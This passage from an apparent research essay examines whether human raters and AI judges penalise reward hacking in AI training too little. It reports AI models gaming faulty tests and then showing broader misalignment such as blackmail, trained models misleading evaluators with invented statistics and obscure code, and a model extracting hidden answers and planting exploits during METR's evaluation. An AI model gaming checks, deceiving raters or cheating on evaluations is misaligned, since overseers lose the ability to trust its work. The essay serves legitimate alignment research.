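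Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same pattern with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so it could earn the reward only by gaming them. They then checked, for example, whether it would blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague to gain influence. Compared with models that had never learned to game, those that gamed without permission did worse on these checks, and those that gamed with permission scored about the same.

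A general message of approval didn't have this effect. Before the model learned to game, Jose and Stastny also trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented gaming as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of gaming and defended this view in debates. But after it learned to game, it was more misaligned than a model that hadn't seen the documents. Its runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined scale where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model.

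A system trained by lenient raters is most comparable to the model that gamed without permission, because both earn rewards for something nobody told them was acceptable. If the comparison holds, lenient raters could teach a system a broader disregard for what people want, not just a habit of quibbling. But the comparison is very uncertain, because the automatic tests in these experiments gave full marks for flagrant cheating, whereas a lenient rater gives a harmless loophole a middling score. Jose and Stastny also mention an outside replication of the Anthropic work that found no measurable benefit from permission.

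Permission can remove the gaming itself in some settings. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models gamed nearly every task while the training prompt included a special instruction, and almost none once the researchers removed it. But the right prompt may still bring the behaviour back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that models trained this way on examples of bad behaviour passed the standard checks, yet misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if that prompt meant the opposite. The problem shrank but didn't disappear when the models learned from their own outputs or from examples that included reasoning.

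Anthropic has already used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026). The paper also cites work in which the method gave only partial protection against reward hacking. Africa and Holmes worry that anyone can type an instruction written in plain English. When they typed the training instruction into models that had learned from harmful examples, 12% to 32% of the answers were misaligned in the cases where the test was informative. Replacing the instruction with an invented word that users can't type reduced this to 8% or less. They conclude that their version hides the bad behaviour rather than deleting it.

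## Do human raters in fact penalise gaming too little?

Human raters probably do penalise gaming too little, mainly because they often don't notice it, as experiments show directly. The evidence that people go easy on gaming they do recognise comes mostly from stories about human characters, so it is much less certain that raters forgive AI systems in the same way.

A rater may fail to penalise gaming because he misses it or because he notices it and accepts it, and the developer gets the same score either way. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to repair a website that keeps crashing, and the agent leaves the fault in place but makes the site restart whenever it fails. One rater sees a working site and gives full marks. Another reads the agent's log and realises that it has repaired nothing, but gives full marks because customers can use the site. More time or a better view of the log would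 help the first rater. The second already knows what happened, and would probably change his score only if the developer told him to judge such work differently.

Researchers can test whether raters notice gaming by paying them to spot errors, which removes most reasons to forgive it. To test whether raters forgive gaming they know about, researchers can tell them what the system did. The best evidence on AI outputs comes from experiments that pay raters to spot errors.

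### Gaming that people miss

One of the earliest examples, described in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), involves a robot hand that had to grasp an object. In 2017, researchers showed people pairs of short video clips, asked which came closer to the goal, and trained the system on their choices. The hand learned to look as if it was holding the object when it wasn't. People chose those clips because the hand appeared on screen to have succeeded, not because they were being generous.

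In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem in text and code. They trained small language models on rewards that stood in for human judgment, then asked people to check the models' outputs from before and after the training. For a reading task, they hired 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each evaluator saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For a programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

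The evaluators earned more for correct decisions (for example, $3 instead of $1.50 per reading question), so they had nothing to gain from excusing a wrong answer.

| Task, and what the training rewarded | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | Evaluators' decisions that were mistaken | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: answers that careful judges would accept | 41.0% before training, 65.1% after | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 6.0 points |
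| Reading: answers that chatbot users would prefer | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 9.4 points |
| Programming: passing two simple tests | 29.6% before, 47.9% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 14.3 points |

The training made the outputs more convincing but barely more likely to be correct. In the first version of the reading task, evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of questions with two possible answers, which is worse than guessing. The evaluators did make an effort. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

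The trained reading models invented statistics and quotations that evaluators found persuasive. They also argued consistently for one answer, whereas the earlier versions sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs that were hard to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator had written but only 26.8% of the full set of tests for that problem. The clearer program that the model wrote before training passed 58.3%.

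No human ratings went into the training behind the programming result. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward agreed with evaluators' judgments almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another (a correlation of .59, compared with .63). The experiment therefore shows that a model trained to pass shallow tests can also get past shallow human review. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

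A wrong answer isn't always gaming, and these models were tiny by current standards. Today's systems would make fewer mistakes on the same questions, but people also give them work that takes far longer than ten minutes to check. The thought experiment in the previous section assumed that raters miss half of all loopholes. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted between 48% and 70% of the models' wrong outputs after the models were trained, so that assumption is at least plausible for hard tasks and hurried raters. Wen and colleagues also point out that companies often use feedback from untrained, anonymous people who may spend only a minute on a comparison.

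In a survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51% of 201 professional developers also said they found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code from AI agents. 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with such code, and only 38% said they relied on automated tests or similar checks. These answers describe how hard reviewing feels. They can't be used to estimate how much gaming gets through, because developers can't report gaming they didn't notice.

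People seem to do better when someone tells them what to look for. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers who use coding agents every day read transcripts of agents at work and marked whether each contained gaming, what kind it was and how hard it was to detect. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But all three may have missed the same things, and the researchers had generated the transcripts to include recognisable types of gaming. A rater who only has to say which of two answers is better has less reason to look for gaming.

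Some gaming also isn't directly visible in the finished work. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and had two AI models judge whether agents took them. In one type of task, which offered no real signal to learn from, both judges found gaming in 41 runs. In all 41, the evidence was in the agent's actions along the way and wasn't directly visible in its code. A rater who saw only the final program would have had little chance of noticing the gaming. The same problem could affect ordinary code review, since *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites earlier research in which developers sometimes checked the final output but paid little attention to the log of an agent's actions.

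### When experts catch a system cheating

Experts who notice gaming still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, faced this choice when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. It also hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests.

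METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating.

| How METR counted detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
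| As success | More than 270 hours | Well beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting the cheating as success makes the model look about 24 times as capable as counting it as failure. Discarding those runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it most needed. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of what the model can do.

None of these rules is obviously right for measuring ability. The model might have been able to complete some of the tasks honestly, and counting those as failures would underestimate its ability. In training, a score also has to discourage cheating, so METR's standard rule makes more sense there. It gives detected cheating no credit, so the leniency gap is zero.

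Even this rule might be too mild for training, because a system that is going to fail a task anyway loses nothing if raters catch it cheating and gains whenever they don't. A tax penalty that only takes back the money has the same problem.

Other researchers use different criteria for cheating. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents difficult assignments in files that also contained a way to cheat, such as a colleague's submitted work. In most of their tasks, even a failed attempt to cheat counts against the agent. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), an AI judge gives each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 marks undesirable behaviour such as looking for solution files, which mostly didn't affect the result. A score of 0.85 marks a strategy aimed at passing the checks without making the intended repair, such as a temporary recovery in place of a lasting fix,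 much like the agent that kept restarting the website.

None of these researchers treats a clear case of gaming as good work. But they set out to measure gaming and defined it in advance, so they are not typical raters. Someone comparing two answers for helpfulness may notice the restarts but not think of them as cheating.

Mild treatment can also be correct. Phan and colleagues point out that an agent asked for a proof may reasonably consult a published one, but this is cheating if the user is testing whether the agent can find a proof on its own. Small changes in wording can also affect what an agent does. An earlier chess test asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms, which left it unclear whether they could use a chess program. Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues instead asked agents to demonstrate their chess ability against other players.

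A rater therefore needs to know what the user expected, which an instruction to "penalise cheating" doesn't specify. Phan and colleagues' rules are a more useful model for rating guidelines. Under these rules, an agent must meet expectations that any sensible person would infer, just as an interviewer doesn't have to list every forbidden trick. The rules also distinguish innocently coming across a clue from following it to the answer. In one of their tests, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next action. A rater with those rules and the full log could easily judge that case.

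### Would people forgive a machine as readily as a person?

No published experiment appears to have tested how people judge an AI system that exploits a loophole, or how people who rate AI outputs judge the loophole stories. In the nearest study, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American adults to rate blame for a theft from 0 to 100. In one story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. In another, an AI system tells a person to make money, and the person decides to hack the accounts. Two further stories differ only in that the instruction includes the hacking.

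| Who hacked the accounts | Blame when told only to make money | Blame when told to hack accounts |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system | 74 | 47 |
| A person | 94 | 87 |

The stories in the first column resemble specification gaming, because hacking satisfies the literal instruction to "make money" but is almost certainly not what the user meant. Participants blamed the AI system about 20 points less than they blamed a person for the same decision, but they still blamed it heavily, and considerably more than the user who gave the innocent instruction (about 50). So people apparently don't excuse an AI system just because its instructions didn't rule something out, at least when it commits a serious crime.

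When the instruction included the hacking, the difference between the AI system and the person doubled to about 40 points. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the system as having little autonomy and so held the user responsible. With milder gaming, raters might likewise blame whoever wrote the instruction if they think the agent was only doing literally what it was told, but might not if they think it chose its own method.

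None of the stories involved a harmless loophole or an AI system that refused, so they can't show how large the leniency gap would be for an AI system. Earlier comparisons of people and machines also had mixed results. Carro and Lagnado cite one study in which people blamed a robot less than a person or a company for the same farming decision. In a second study, on healthcare, people and machines received similar blame. In a third, people blamed robots more than humans for failing to make the utilitarian choice in a moral dilemma.

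Besides, raters can give a system a low score without blaming it, just as someone can return a faulty kettle without thinking it did anything wrong. If raters regard an AI system as a product, many of the reasons for going easy on Omar no longer apply. They don't have to live with it or worry about looking petty, and they probably don't give it credit for respecting anyone's authority.

Partial obedience is different, because it can make an output useful whoever produced it. The two sheets of paper Yvette put in the copier would be just as useful if a robot had put them there. A website that restarts itself is better for customers than one that stays down. Raters may therefore favour a gamed output over an honest failure for practical reasons, even if they feel no sympathy for the system. This would look like leniency in the scores, and the effect would be greatest where the gaming gives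 users some of what they wanted.

Flattery is harder to classify. Phan and colleagues describe research in which people sometimes preferred answers that agreed with the user, and training on those preferences made models less truthful. We can't tell from the preference alone whether a rater believed the agreeable answer or recognised the flattery and liked it anyway.

### Automated tests and AI judges

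Human raters provide only part of the feedback used in training, because paying people to judge every output would cost too much, as Wen and colleagues note. Reward models judge outputs in their place. Developers also train agents at large scale on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result, for example by running tests on the agent's code.

Developers can remove leniency by replacing human ratings with automated tests, which an output either passes or fails. But tests can still miss gaming, and an output that passes by gaming gets the same reward as an honest success. Gaming may be missed more often if the tests are easier to fool than a person. In an example from Phan and colleagues, agents gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. They also learned to address reviewers their instructions had never mentioned, and Anthropic rolled back the training run.

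AI judges could fail in both ways. They learn from human writing and often from human ratings, so they may have learned human leniency. Murthy and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving eight language models the same stories and questions as their 180 adults. Six of the models, including GPT-3.5, predicted significantly less trouble for loopholes than for refusal. Four predicted that loopholes would upset the person who made the request significantly less. *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior in Children* (Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, used the stories about parents. Four of the six models in that comparison distinguished obeying, loopholes and refusal about as well as children did.

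The models didn't reliably reproduce human judgments, though. They rated loopholes more leniently than refusal, as people do, but none rated them as significantly funnier. Most also overestimated how much trouble people would get into for obeying. One model, Tk-Instruct-11B, predicted that a speaker would be less upset by a loophole than by refusal, but not reliably more upset by a loophole than by obedience. In training, failing to rank obedience above loopholes would do more harm than rating loopholes more leniently than refusal.

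These models are very old, and all the characters were people. The newer paper *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* tested whether models use loopholes, not how models judge them. Its scenarios avoided major risks, partly because safety training could have affected the answers.

Two studies of moral judgment give some reason not to assume that newer models share people's views of loopholes. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), models matched human ratings on 30 moral scenarios that were close to their training data, but when the researchers changed a few words, the models often missed the change in meaning. For example, people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of *rightfully* convicted prisoners than *wrongfully* convicted ones, while the models rated the two similarly. Judging a loophole depends on similar details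 of wording, so a model could agree with people about Omar and disagree about a new case.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that for 38% of the everyday dilemmas tested, models' verdicts stayed the same after superficial changes to the text but flipped when the story was told from another point of view. An agent's report of its own work is also written from one point of view, so a judge that reads only the report might be more lenient than one that reads a neutral log of the same actions.

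AI judges do better when researchers ask them specifically to find gaming. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared an AI judge with human review on programming tasks where agents could edit the tests or write the expected answers into their code. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. In the *BAITBENCH* tasks, two AI judges agreed on 98% of runs when the shortcut involved near-duplicate data, but on only 86% in the tasks with no signal. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, fell from 0.94 to 0.52, so much of the 86% could be chance. Two AI judges that agree may also share a blind spot, and according to the *BAITBENCH* paper, its evidence measure isn't the probability that a human would detect the exploit.

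AI models appear less strict about their own behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In the institute's cyber tests, models asked afterwards about their banned shortcuts called them wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The models may have been lenient, but they could also have been hiding something they recognised as cheating. Either would be a reason not to let a system grade its own work.

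### Which failure does more damage?

When a system can do a task properly, missed gaming is probably a larger problem than lenient penalties, as the thought experiment suggested. Wen and colleagues' evaluators often accepted wrong outputs even though they earned more for judging correctly, and being stricter wouldn't have helped them with errors they didn't see.

Some evidence also supports the argument that raters already punish gaming enough when they see it. METR gives detected cheating no credit, and Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed an AI system heavily for a crime that its instructions hadn't ruled out. But these cases are flagrant, and the people judging them knew exactly what the system had done. These cases are weak evidence of how raters would judge an agent that restarts a website, because raters could see that trick and still find the result useful.

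Raters' leniency is most likely to matter when no honest output succeeds at the task. Better detection of gaming might not help then, because a rater may prefer the gamed output to an admission of failure even after reading the log.

Raters may also partly notice gaming. After the training in Wen and colleagues' programming task, evaluators accepted more wrong programs, but they were only 75% sure about most of the additional ones. Wen and colleagues suspect that the evaluators knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. The evaluators still approved the programs, and a yes-or-no rating would have hidden their doubts from the developer.

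Onlookers in the punishment experiments held back from punishing when they weren't sure that anyone had broken a norm, and raters with a vague suspicion may do the same. Telling raters to be stricter could make them mark down honest work that merely looks odd. Showing them the agent's log would let them check whether they were right.
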